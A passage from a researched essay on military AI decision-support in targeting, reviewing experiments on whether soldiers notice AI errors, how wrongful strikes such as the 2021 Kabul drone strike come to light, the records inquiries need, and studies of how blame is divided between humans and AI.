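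The dates also complicate the comparison. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had given many people direct experience of AI mistakes. Participants' ideas of what an "AI algorithm" can do may have changed in between, although the researchers argue that the gap does not matter because the aircraft pictures were the same. More civilians agreed than disagreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed. Testing a group of civilian students in 2025 would have helped to separate the effect of West Point from that of the three-year gap.

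Michael Horowitz, who worked on both studies, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*). Kahn and colleagues call for similar tests of non-commissioned officers, officers later in their careers and members of other services.

The study tested for errors of commission but not errors of omission. In the rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so the researchers could not tell whether anyone relied on the system to raise an alarm.

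### Trusting one's own eyes

The cadets at West Point saw a still picture and then received a verdict. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the AI's labels appeared on moving footage while participants decided whether to shoot. It took place in August and September 2024 with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, most of them in their third year.

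Each trainee played a gunner protecting colleagues from 500 metres away with a remotely controlled weapon. The orders allowed the gunner to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In 12 clips of about 20 seconds each, a stranger appeared with a rifle or a camera, or, in a second series, with a gun or a phone. Some clips carried labels that imitated object-recognition software, and half of these labels were wrong. The trainee moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot.

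The first 54 participants made the correct decision 77.6% of the time, and the labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that the footage was so clear that nobody needed help, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 trainees. Correct decisions fell to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect. These trainees decided correctly in 72.2% of the clips with wrong labels, 69.4% of those with right labels and 66.7% of those with no labels.

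The sample is small enough that chance could explain the order, and it would be strange if wrong labels really helped. Twenty-seven people each watched 12 clips, which gives 324 decisions, or 108 for each kind of label, so each step between those percentages represents only three decisions. A sample this small could easily fail to show a real effect of ten percentage points. The Australian result is therefore compatible with the one from West Point, where wrong advice changed the cadets' answers in about 8% of the rounds in which they received it.

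Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues argue in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that both enthusiasts and critics of military AI wrongly assume that soldiers will pay attention to it. People may trust what they can see for themselves more than an unfamiliar machine. The researchers' warning that labels could be wrong may also have encouraged participants to rely on their own eyes. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after spotting a false one. That was reasonable when half of the labels were wrong, but a gunner who did the same with software that was wrong once in a hundred times would be ignoring good information.

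The trainees ignored the AI but still made many errors. The researchers' model estimated that when a stranger wore military clothing and the AI's label was wrong, participants who saw the clear footage decided correctly 94% of the time if the stranger held a rifle, but only 32% of the time if the stranger held a camera. About two in three therefore shot a person who was not holding a weapon, and with blurred footage about four in five did. The researchers attributed these errors to the camera's unusual shape. Correct labels could have prevented many of these shots if the trainees had heeded them, but the model showed no significant benefit.

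Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless describe the trainees as hesitant to fire. They report that in the clear footage, trainees decided correctly 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. These figures are hard to reconcile with the camera clips or with the overall rate of 77.6%. The totals fit much better if 96.1% is the share of decisions to hold fire that were correct and 68.9% is the share of shots that were correct. In that case, trainees should not have fired nearly a third of their shots.

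After each clip, participants said whether they felt they had made the right decision. They were very confident even when they were wrong, and more confident with the blurred footage than with the clear footage. This bears on the claim that many mistakes will never come to light, because a gunner who feels sure of a wrong shot has no reason to report it, whether or not software contributed to the mistake.

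The experiment most closely resembles the situation of a weapon crew with live video. The approving officer usually has a file of other people's conclusions. If a bus garage is mislabeled in the file as a fuel depot, the officer may have no image of the site to check the label against.

### Reluctance to approve a strike

The Israeli experiments are closer to the approving officer's situation. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky ran them with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa. They built a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and presented participants with possible strikes, based on intelligence from either the system or human intelligence officers.

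Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people rather than AI. The difference was especially clear when the strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and civilian property. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls this "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". The study is the strongest evidence so far against the idea that soldiers naturally defer to AI, because its sample is more than eight times the size of the West Point study's and comes from an army that has used such systems in war.

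The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* gives the project's main question as whether decision-makers would defer more to AI-generated intelligence or rely more on human assessments. Neither that description nor the abstract mentions recommendations that the researchers had deliberately made false. Comparing approval rates for the two sources measures willingness to approve, so it is weaker evidence that military personnel notice AI mistakes. To measure detection, the researchers would also need to compare approval rates for sound and faulty recommendations.

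Officers can be more cautious about AI-supplied intelligence without being any better at finding its mistakes. In an invented example, officers review 1,000 target nominations, of which 50 are wrong. They approve 80% when the intelligence comes from people and 60% when it comes from AI, but cannot tell good nominations from bad ones in either case. With human intelligence they approve 760 sound targets and 40 wrong ones. With AI they approve 570 sound targets and 30 wrong ones. That is 10 fewer wrong targets, but 5% of the approved targets are wrong either way.

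Shereshevsky also says that the team found no automation bias, which in this experiment means that participants did not favour intelligence from AI over intelligence from human officers. They could still have trusted both sources too much. Participants' greater wariness of the AI is a bias only if the system was at least as reliable as the officers. Those who had heard about errors in Gaza may have had good reason to hesitate. Shereshevsky calls this a single study with clear limitations.

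### What explanations changed

The Israeli researchers also tested "explainable AI" features, which show users some of the information behind a recommendation. A commenter on Schneier on Security described these as three points of source data attached to each strike scenario. According to Shereshevsky, more detailed information eliminated the gap between AI and human intelligence. The explanations also encouraged participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully, according to the abstract.

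Whether this would prevent wrongful strikes depends on whether the extra approvals go to sound files or faulty ones. In the invented example, suppose explanations raise approval of the AI's nominations from 60% to 80%. If officers still cannot tell sound files from faulty ones, they will approve 40 wrong targets instead of 30. If the explanations help them reject 30 of the 50 faulty files while approving more of the sound ones, they will approve only 20 wrong targets. Both outcomes would look like reduced aversion in a study that recorded only approvals.

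The content of the explanation also matters. For the bus garage, the system might list a satellite identification, heavy vehicle traffic and an intercepted call about fuel. A colonel would probably find this reassuring. If the list also showed that the satellite identification was eight years old, the colonel would have a reason to ask for a new picture. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that prompt users to verify the output independently work better.

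### What senior officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) also provides evidence from serving officers, though it concerns their attitudes. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad. His conjoint survey randomly varied several features of a described system to estimate how much each one mattered.

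The officers trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, left humans some control and was subject to international oversight. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko concludes that this contradicts earlier claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. In an earlier commentary, *Trust but verify* (2024), Lushenko reported that service members questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-equal power.

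These officers are more senior than the cadets, and some may later approve strikes. But an officer who prefers precise, well-supervised systems can still miss a false statement in a fluent summary. Lushenko also warns that trust can be partly performative, because leaders set norms about technology and subordinates follow them. An officer who answers cautiously in an anonymous survey may behave differently under a commander who expects everyone to use the software.

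### From a quiet room to a targeting cell

The experiments' main strength is random assignment. In the aircraft task, participants were randomly given right or wrong advice from either an AI or a person. Differences in their responses can therefore be traced to the advice, which is rarely possible in an operation. The results also show what people can do when they have time to look and nobody is pressing them for an answer.

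The aircraft task took cadets a median of 12 minutes. The Australian clips lasted about 20 seconds each, and some trainees complained that they felt no urgency. Nobody had been awake all night or had a superior waiting for more targets, and wrong answers killed no one. With real stakes, an officer who fears killing a family might check the file again, while fear of letting an attacker escape could make an officer less careful. Officers in combat could therefore do better or worse than the cadets' 8.3%.

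The share of wrong advice may matter even more. About half of the AI's advice in the aircraft task and half of the labels in the Australian clips were wrong. Errors that frequent gave participants good reason to stay alert. Reviewers in a targeting cell may see so few errors that they stop looking for them. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments use AI that is right 80% of the time and longer scenarios with more people moving about. An accuracy of 80% is still well below what Israeli officers reportedly attributed to Lavender.

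Participants also knew that researchers were watching them. Another reader on Schneier's blog wondered whether this explained why the Israeli results differed from the reports of 20-second approvals. It may be part of the explanation, but the results and the reports could both be accurate even if soldiers behaved naturally in the experiment. RUSI attributes the hurried checks in Gaza to a likely mixture of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue. Pressure and fatigue can lead soldiers to approve targets with little scrutiny even if they don't especially trust the AI.

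Kahn and colleagues argue that senior officers are at fault if they write standing orders for staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Experiments on individuals cannot detect this problem, so the researchers suggest testing whole teams.

The evidence therefore counts against the claim that military personnel automatically believe AI, but it is consistent with reports that some units approved AI nominations with hardly any scrutiny. The Israeli officer B. saw no value in the human check, and being more sceptical of the software would not have given B. more than 20 seconds to review each file.

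## How mistakes come to light afterwards

An officer who misses an error in a target file may still learn of it after the strike. The first check is damage assessment, in which staff study video or images to judge whether the weapon hit its aim point and what it destroyed. This does not establish that the aim point was the right one. If a missile destroys a bus garage that a database lists as a fuel depot, diesel burning in the yard will seem to confirm the listing, and staff will record that a fuel depot was destroyed.

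The New York Times found real cases of this kind in the Pentagon's confidential assessments of civilian deaths in the air war against Islamic State (ISIS). Azmat Khan's articles on the files, reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, describe a strike in July 2016 on the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar. US special operations forces reported killing 85 fighters at three "staging areas", but they had bombed houses where villagers were sheltering and killed more than 120 people. In another Syrian village, operators hit a truck and saw secondary explosions. They took the explosions and some white bags in a compound as evidence of an explosives factory. The bags most likely held cotton, but the operators then received approval to bomb three buildings.

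*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, by CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, distinguishes two main ways in which forces kill civilians by accident. They may harm civilians near a real enemy target (collateral damage) or mistake a civilian target for an enemy one (misidentification). Collateral damage is easier to notice, because an analyst may see an unexpected person on the video. After a misidentification, the staff already have an explanation for the bodies and may count them as dead fighters.

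### How each route to discovery can fail

Video review can catch an error that operators missed. In November 2015, US forces struck a building in Ramadi, Iraq, after seeing a man drag an "unknown heavy object" inside. Analysts later replayed 17 minutes of grainy footage on a 62-inch screen and concluded that the object was a child. Reviewers often have far less footage. After a strike in Mosul in January 2017, they had 82 seconds of video, saw no dead civilians and rejected the allegation. The Pentagon acknowledged in September 2020, after years of questions from the Times, that the strike had killed 16. In other cases, smoke hid the scene or the unit had not kept the recording. An analyst who captured strike imagery said that when superiors knew they had hit a bad target, they would tell the camera operators to look elsewhere.

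A crew's own report is most likely to reveal a mistake when the victims can talk to the people who fired. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos describes commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. His snipers and machine gunners agreed on where the enemy was, he authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos learned of it from a panicked radio call and immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible. Civilians under a drone have no radio link to its crew, and the crew may also have caused the error by misreading the scene. Investigators of a 2010 strike in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province blamed both inaccurate reporting by a drone crew and poor analysis at two command posts, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

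A civilian-harm assessment begins when somebody inside or outside the military alleges that a strike hurt civilians. An officer checks the allegation against strike logs, and most rejected cases never reach video review. More than half of the rejections happened because the officer found no matching strike, or too many possible matches, in logs that were sometimes incomplete or wrong. In one case, people on social media reported a strike on a funeral in Mosul. The officer searched for strikes near the closest cemetery, found none and closed the case. The mourners had been at the dead man's home, where the bomb killed 11 people. In many cases, the unit that carried out a strike also assessed it.

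*Journalists and aid groups* can visit the site and talk to people, and about 37% of the allegations that the military accepted came from their earlier work on the ground. But they reach only some places. In 2021, Times reporters visited 15 households in Barang, a remote Afghan hamlet, and found that the households had lost an average of five civilian relatives each, mostly in airstrikes. Most people there had never spoken to a journalist, and no Pentagon press release mentioned any of the incidents.

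Survivors usually know at once that the dead were civilians. They may not know which country dropped the bomb, what it was aiming at or how to complain, and the military may reject their evidence over a detail. One witness correctly said that three bombs had hit an electrical substation in Mosul. The military dismissed the allegation partly because the witness's account of the third bomb did not match its own imagery. The military reversed that decision after the Times reported at least 18 civilian deaths.

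The Pentagon has since reduced its ability to find such mistakes. The law professor Rebecca Crootof writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) that the Pentagon hired about 166 people after 2022 to reduce civilian harm, and that under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth it eliminated their positions and closed the offices set up for the work.

### The Kabul drone strike of August 2021

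On 26 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and scores of Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, US analysts had intelligence that another attack was coming and would involve a white Toyota Corolla. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) recounts how they saw a white Corolla stop at what they believed was an ISIS compound and followed it for hours. When it pulled into a courtyard near the airport, they authorised a strike.

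The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old who worked for an American food charity. According to Truthout, the analysts mistook the water containers in the car for explosives. The missile killed Ahmadi and nine others. The Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, lists them by name. Seven were children, three of them aged two or three.

Officials announced that they had thwarted an attack, but military analysts reported internally within minutes that the strike might have killed civilians. Within three hours, they had reviewed the footage frame by frame and concluded that it had killed at least three children. The Dallas Express reports that an officer told two senior commanders in Afghanistan, yet US Central Command said publicly later that day that it was "unclear" whether civilians had died. Officials also suggested that a secondary explosion might have caused any deaths,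 which would have fitted the belief that the car held a bomb. In the following days, General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called the strike "righteous", according to the military magazine Coffee or Die.

Reporters overturned this account by reconstructing Ahmadi's day. The New York Times obtained security-camera footage from the charity's office, interviewed relatives and colleagues, and found no evidence of a bomb. On 17 September, 19 days after the strike, the head of Central Command called it "a tragic mistake", as CBS News reported.

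Central Command first reviewed the strike, which killed 10 civilians in Afghanistan. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then ordered a second review from outside the chain of command, led by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general. Said's team took 45 days and interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. He concluded that the people involved had truly believed they faced an imminent threat, and he attributed the deaths to errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias.

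The footage contained evidence of a child at the site two minutes before launch. In Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, Said warned against judging the team by what a later reviewer could find: "I had the luxury of time to review that data over weeks." Central Command's investigators noted that the video feed had obscured the identity of civilians, according to the monitoring group Airwars.

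Said, who investigated the Kabul drone strike for the Pentagon, found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing an "aggregate process breakdown". He recommended no discipline and left that decision to commanders. The military held nobody accountable. Larry Lewis, a CNA researcher who had advised the Pentagon on civilian harm for years, told PBS NewsHour that this was "not surprising".

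The public received a one-page summary of Said's findings, but the full report stayed classified. The analysts' early warnings became public only in January 2023, after the Times sued and obtained 66 redacted pages of Central Command's investigation (JURIST, *New York Times releases redacted US military report*, 2023).

The published accounts describe people misreading video, with no AI system advising them, so the Kabul strike cannot show whether officers would blame software. The officials who admitted the mistake accepted blame on behalf of the institution rather than passing it to a subordinate or a contractor, and nobody faced personal consequences. Analysts concluded within three hours that children had died, but the deaths did not show that the car was the wrong target, and officials did not admit this until 17 September. The public might never have heard of the mistake if the strike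 had not taken place in a capital city, where reporters could find the family and the employer.

### What the Pentagon's casualty files recorded

The Times archive helps to show how unusual Kabul was. It holds 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments that the US-led coalition made of strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military judged 216 of the 1,311 allegations (about one in six) "credible", meaning that the strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. Investigators visited the site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two.

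No file contains a finding of wrongdoing or a record of disciplinary action, and only one mentions a possible violation of the rules of engagement. The assessors recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12% of the credible cases. Captain Bill Urban, a Central Command spokesman, told the Times that an honest mistake made on the best available information is not in itself a reason for discipline.

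The files might not record every punishment, because their purpose was to decide whether civilians had been harmed. They also exclude Afghanistan, where the US military disciplined personnel after the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz. Even so, most of these cases ended before anyone investigated who had been careless, which made punishment unlikely.

The files also suggest that assessors recognised some kinds of error much more readily than others. Misidentification played a part in 4% of the Pentagon's cases. At the casualty sites the Times visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The reporters did not choose sites at random, so the two percentages do not give a reliable rate of missed errors. But the gap is in the direction one would expect if civilians killed through misidentification are often counted as fighters.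 In a dissenting footnote to a 2018 Pentagon study, Lewis and a colleague predicted such an undercount because the United States had few troops on the ground to check.

The archive cannot show how many mistakes went unrecognised, because it included a strike only if somebody made an allegation or the military spotted a problem itself. Even a strike that killed a whole family would be missing if no neighbour, reporter or analyst raised the matter.

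### Half of the incidents in Afghanistan

Researchers found far more misidentification in Afghanistan. Crootof cites experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half of those in Afghanistan. Her source, a 2022 CNA report by Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski, gives the share as "about half the time", but the 2,000 incidents also include ones in Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. CNA does not state how many Afghan cases the estimate is based on.

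*Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), an earlier paper by Lewis for Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, part of the Pentagon's Joint Staff, calls misidentification the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. It cites the Joint Civilian Casualty Study of August 2010, which the Pentagon later declassified with heavy redactions as *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2010). The study's core team of four used the coalition's casualty database and interviews from across Afghanistan. They warned that some of the data was poor or missing and that legal investigations varied in detail.

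Lewis worked on all three documents, so they do not confirm one another independently. "About half" is best read as an informed estimate by analysts with unusual access to classified records. The figure also covers more than airstrikes. Many Afghan cases were shootings at checkpoints, where soldiers could walk up to the car and see whom they had killed. That may help explain why the share is so much higher than the 4% in the files on Iraq and Syria.

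The finding mattered because US commanders had been trying to fix the wrong problem. Between 2006 and 2008, they tried to reduce civilian deaths on the assumption that their forces were hitting real enemies and also harming people nearby, but incidents kept rising. After analysts examined the causes in 2009, commanders changed their guidance on airstrikes and checkpoints, and civilian harm fell by 20% within a year, according to CNA.

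### Correcting the wrong decision

In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) tested whether people make a similar mistake when AI systems advise them and the result comes later. They recruited 30 adults, all video-game players, and analysed data from 26. The US Office of Naval Research funded the work, but the paper does not describe the participants as military personnel.

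Each participant commanded a naval force in six games of up to seven minutes. Once a minute they had 30 seconds to divide five aircraft between protecting their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many to use in defence and another how many to use in attack. Both gave imperfect advice. The final score appeared after a series of decisions that had affected one another.

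The timing of the defence mattered most. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, while the defensive AI adviser favoured sending them immediately and in a batch. The timing of the attack made less difference, yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late and kept the same defence. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players often failed to identify the decision that had lost them the game and corrected the wrong AI's advice.

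The researchers give no percentage for how often this happened. They inferred it from what players changed, and have not yet analysed the questionnaires in which players explained their thinking. A player might have known that the defence was at fault but found the attack easier to adjust. Some players did change their defence after a loss, including many who had followed the pattern that the defensive adviser favoured. The researchers treated the highest-scoring strategy as the "right" one without proving that it was optimal. With only 26 people, the study is suggestive evidence that delayed results lead people to fix the wrong thing.

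An approving officer has a harder problem than the players, who made at most seven decisions per game, had two advisers and could watch the score as they played. An officer who learns of a wrong strike weeks later has to think back through a translation tool, a language model's summary, a ranking, a database and several colleagues. In the garage case, a colonel might order longer video surveillance of nearby houses. That could protect the neighbours next time, but the outdated label would remain in the database.

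The delay also allows the same fault to cause more deaths. To use invented rates, suppose an officer approves 20 strikes a day and one in 100 rests on an outdated record. If the first mistake takes 19 days to surface, the time the Kabul error took to surface publicly, the officer will have approved another 380 strikes by then, about four of them wrong for the same reason.

### The records an inquiry needs

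To find the right cause, an investigator has to reconstruct what the approving officer saw at the time. The current database is not enough, because somebody may have corrected the entry after the strike. Running the software again is not enough either, because the Pentagon replaced the language model in Maven during 2026, and even an unchanged model can produce different text from the same question. For the garage strike, an investigator would need at least the following.

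| Record | Question it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| The text, images and scores on the colonel's screen | Did the colonel see that the identification was eight years old? |
| The source material and database entry as they stood that day | Did the software make the error or pass it on? |
| The model's version and settings, and the question typed | Which other target files might contain the same error? |
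| Every edit to the summary, with its author and time | Did the model or a person add the word "military"? |
| How long each reviewer had the file open, and which sources they opened | Did anyone look at the original photograph? |
| Objections and the replies to them | Did anyone doubt the label, and who overruled them? |

The display matters because investigators often see more than the operators did. The reviewers in Ramadi recognised the child on a large screen, but it would be unfair to assume the same shape was clear on a small one. Time records also need careful reading. An officer cannot check several sources in twenty seconds, but a file that stayed open for ten minutes may have gone unread while the officer took a call.

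A strike in Mosul in March 2016 shows the value of recording objections. Surveillance video showed ten children playing near a suspected chemical-weapons plant, and officers classified them as passing through. A representative of the US Agency for International Development argued that they probably lived there. The officers dismissed the warning, and the strike killed 21 members of an extended family at dinner. The assessment recorded the objection, so later readers can tell that the officers considered the danger and misjudged it.

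Some of this recording is already routine in research. Parakh and Feigh logged every AI suggestion, every human choice and the time each decision took. Investigators of real incidents have also used digital records. CNA used data from combat systems, along with investigation reports and media accounts, to reconstruct a friendly-fire incident from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It found that the pilot had linked threat information to the wrong location, a cause nobody had understood before.

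The Pentagon's casualty files contained much of the evidence needed, including intelligence, video and chat logs, but many files were missing attachments. The forms had no specific boxes for the factors behind a fatal error, and the few fields for causes and lessons were mostly empty or redacted. This made it hard to search the 1,311 assessments for a repeated fault, such as an old database entry that had misled several units.

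## Whom people blame when a human and a machine share a decision

Suppose an inquiry into the bus garage strike recovers every record it needs. The records show that a clerk never updated the database, a language model added the word "military", an analyst confirmed the depot label and a colonel approved the strike. The investigators now know the causes, but everyone involved still has a reason to say that someone or something else was at fault.

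### Where the blame can go

Blame can move down to the analyst whose name is beside the label. This benefits superiors because one careless click is easier to explain than a fault in a system they want to keep using. The chapter *Bad, Mad and Cooked* (Devitt, 2022) cites political scientist Neta Crawford's observation that militaries typically blame individuals, not their own processes, for disproportionate civilian harm.

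The analyst can pass blame back up by saying that the colonel, or a general above the colonel, demanded more targets than anyone could check. The colonel can blame the intelligence staff, since an approving officer relies on their work and the file looked complete. This excuse is hard to refute because it is often partly true. The intelligence staff can then make the same excuse about the database office.

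If the inquiry finds that the language model invented a fact, officers can also blame the supplier. Officials who bought the software have less reason to do so, because it invites questions about the purchase. The supplier can reply that a human approved the strike.

Blaming the machine itself suits nearly everyone, because no one loses a job and a software update appears to settle the matter. The philosopher John Danaher has warned that manufacturers, owners and users could exploit people's readiness to blame robots (recounted in Kneer and Christen, 2023, *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*).

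These moves are easier when nobody can separate what each person and machine contributed. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) calls it fraught to assign credit or blame even to an autonomous weapon, because such weapons operate within larger systems of people and decision-support software. In the garage case, everyone could truthfully blame somebody else.

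### Whether following the software protects an officer

The argument that AI will shield commanders from blame rests on Hay's point, made for the Modern War Institute, that a wrong decision is easier to defend if the software recommended it.

Suppose an officer expects 3 units of blame for following software that turns out to be wrong and 8 for overriding software that turns out to be right (these numbers are invented). If the officer thinks there is a 60% chance that the software is wrong, the expected blame is 1.8 units for following it (60% of 3) and 3.2 for overriding it (40% of 8). An officer who cared only about avoiding blame would therefore follow advice they believed was probably wrong, and would override it only if they were more than about 73% sure of an error. That threshold would fall to 50% if superiors blamed both mistakes equally, and to about 27% if they swapped the two amounts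 of blame.

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) describes how confidence scores and procedural checks can act as a "moral car wash" that shields leaders psychologically, so that they experience a killing as technically authorised and not as their own decision. The algorithm then becomes a "synthetic scapegoat", although the commander's authority has not changed.

Neither Hay nor Filler shows that the excuse protects an officer from blame. Hay cites research in which people who relied heavily on AI spent less time evaluating its explanations, but this is evidence only that they checked less. Whether the excuse works depends on what other people think of the officer afterwards.

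### How onlookers judge

Kneer and Christen asked 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany to read about a General Smith, who sends an aircraft to bomb an enemy factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. For some participants the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and for others it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general from 1 to 7.

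Participants in Kneer and Christen's study were quite willing to hold the AI morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. This gives some support to the idea that AI shields people from blame. But the AI in the study, EMEX2, is an autonomous weapon that deliberately commits a war crime. Onlookers may be less forgiving of an officer who approves a wrong target nomination, because the officer has made the decision personally.

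Another experiment suggests that supervision does make a difference, and can shift blame towards the supervisor and away from others. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged the supervisor of a supervised AI system or robot more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. When the system was autonomous, they assigned more responsibility to the other parties that the law might hold liable.

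The person blamed may not have had a fair chance to prevent the harm. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* describes a study in which people divided responsibility for a crash among a driver, an automated car and its manufacturer. They blamed drivers for crashes the drivers could not reasonably avoid.

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) examines whom people blame when a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to the same harm. Its three studies, with 628 participants, used scenarios from automated driving, medicine and military decision-making. In each scenario, the human and the machine each either followed or broke a norm, meaning an accepted standard of conduct.

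In the first two studies, participants blamed an agent that broke a norm more than one that followed it, whether the agent was a human or a machine. In the third, the more they blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. A colonel could therefore draw less blame by showing that the software broke a rule and that the colonel broke none.

But a colonel who failed to check the file as required has also broken a norm. Meier and colleagues studied agents acting independently, while an approving officer has a duty to supervise the software's proposals. The results on norms suggest that "the system recommended it" will be a weak excuse where people expect officers to check, and a stronger one where officers have orders to trust the system.

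People may also blame someone more for holding fire than for launching a strike. Gall and Stanton's *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* summarises an experiment by Malle and colleagues (2019) about a strike that might stop a terrorist attack but kill a child. Participants blamed a human drone pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. This supports the idea, although the pilot was not deciding whether to follow a machine's advice.

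### How the people involved judge

Someone who took part in the decision has a reputation to protect, but also knows things an onlooker does not, such as how little time there was. Their account can therefore be both self-serving and accurate.

Gall and Stanton analysed data from 31 volunteers, recruited through Facebook, who guided aircraft to safety in an air-traffic game with advice from artificial teammates. Each volunteer held a two-star rank. The teammates had one, two or three stars and were shown with either a human face or a machine-like picture. All the teammates made errors at the same rate. After each of 24 missions, the volunteers rated how much their teammate was to blame on a scale from 1 to 7.

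Across all missions, they gave human-like teammates with three stars an average blame score of 3.55, compared with 2.93 for those with one star. This gap of 0.62 widened to 0.92 in hard missions. But the averages for machine-like teammates were almost identical, at 3.19 for three stars and 3.22 for one.

The effect of rank is doubtful, and Gall and Stanton urge caution about it, because the volunteers did not see the three-star teammates as more leader-like than the others. They also conclude that people blamed themselves more when working with low-ranking, human-like teammates, but both questions were only about the teammate's blame. The results for machine-like teammates are more relevant to software such as Maven, which has no face or rank, and they show no effect of rank.

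In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020), two engineers at Tel Aviv University, compared participants directly with onlookers. They put 60 engineering students into pairs. One student in each pair sorted factory items into sound and defective by looking at rectangles of different heights, while an alert system gave advice with a red or green light. The other student sat behind and watched.

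One of the two alert systems was exactly as good as the students. The students doing the task nevertheless rated their own ability at 4.3 out of 7 and the system's at about 3.7, while observers who encountered this system first rated it at 5.0 and the student using it at 4.4. The users treated the system's mistakes as a sign of poor quality but were more lenient about their own, as one would expect if people involved in a failure tend to blame the machine.

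The other alert system was much better than the students. With this system, observers rated the users' responsibility at 3.1, while the users rated their own at 2.5. This difference is consistent with the fear that managers will overestimate how much an operator contributed. But it is small, and the ratings came from questions about relying on the system, not about guilt.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied what happens when software narrows a person's choices. They recruited 280 people online to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, and analysed data from 274 of them. The screen showed six possible actions, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them available by greying out the rest. Participants had seven seconds to select an action or reject them all. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

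People with one option felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, while those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. All groups rated the developer equally responsible, so people with one option did not shift responsibility to the developer. It is unclear whether the number of options affected how responsible people held the AI. The paper's abstract reports no change, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one option and six.

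Participants with a single option could still press "reject", but they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues point out that rejecting could not save the drone, so it was hardly a real choice. An officer approving strikes has more of a choice, since refusing a strike on a garage saves the mechanics. The finding that two options preserved the feeling of responsibility is only partly reassuring, because a designer could add a useless second option and leave operators feeling responsible for an outcome they could not change.

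Sharing a task with a machine does not always make people feel less responsible. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, suggests that one reason for automation bias is diffusion of responsibility, the weakening of responsibility in a shared task. But when Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) had people divide money jointly with either another person or a machine, the type of partner made no difference to how responsible or guilty they felt. A game about money, however, is weak evidence of how people would feel after a fatal strike.

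All these experiments involved students, volunteers or people recruited to judge invented scenarios. There appears to be no published study in which serving officers said whom they blamed after a mistake in their own AI-assisted operations. The Israeli experiments with military personnel measured willingness to approve strikes, and the survey of American war-college students measured trust. Hay says the US Army cannot assume civilian findings will carry over and must gather its own evidence in realistic training. Researchers could plant a wrong target nomination in such training, let a unit act on it, and record how each member explained the result before and after learning that a superior would read the explanation.

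### Crumple zones and shields

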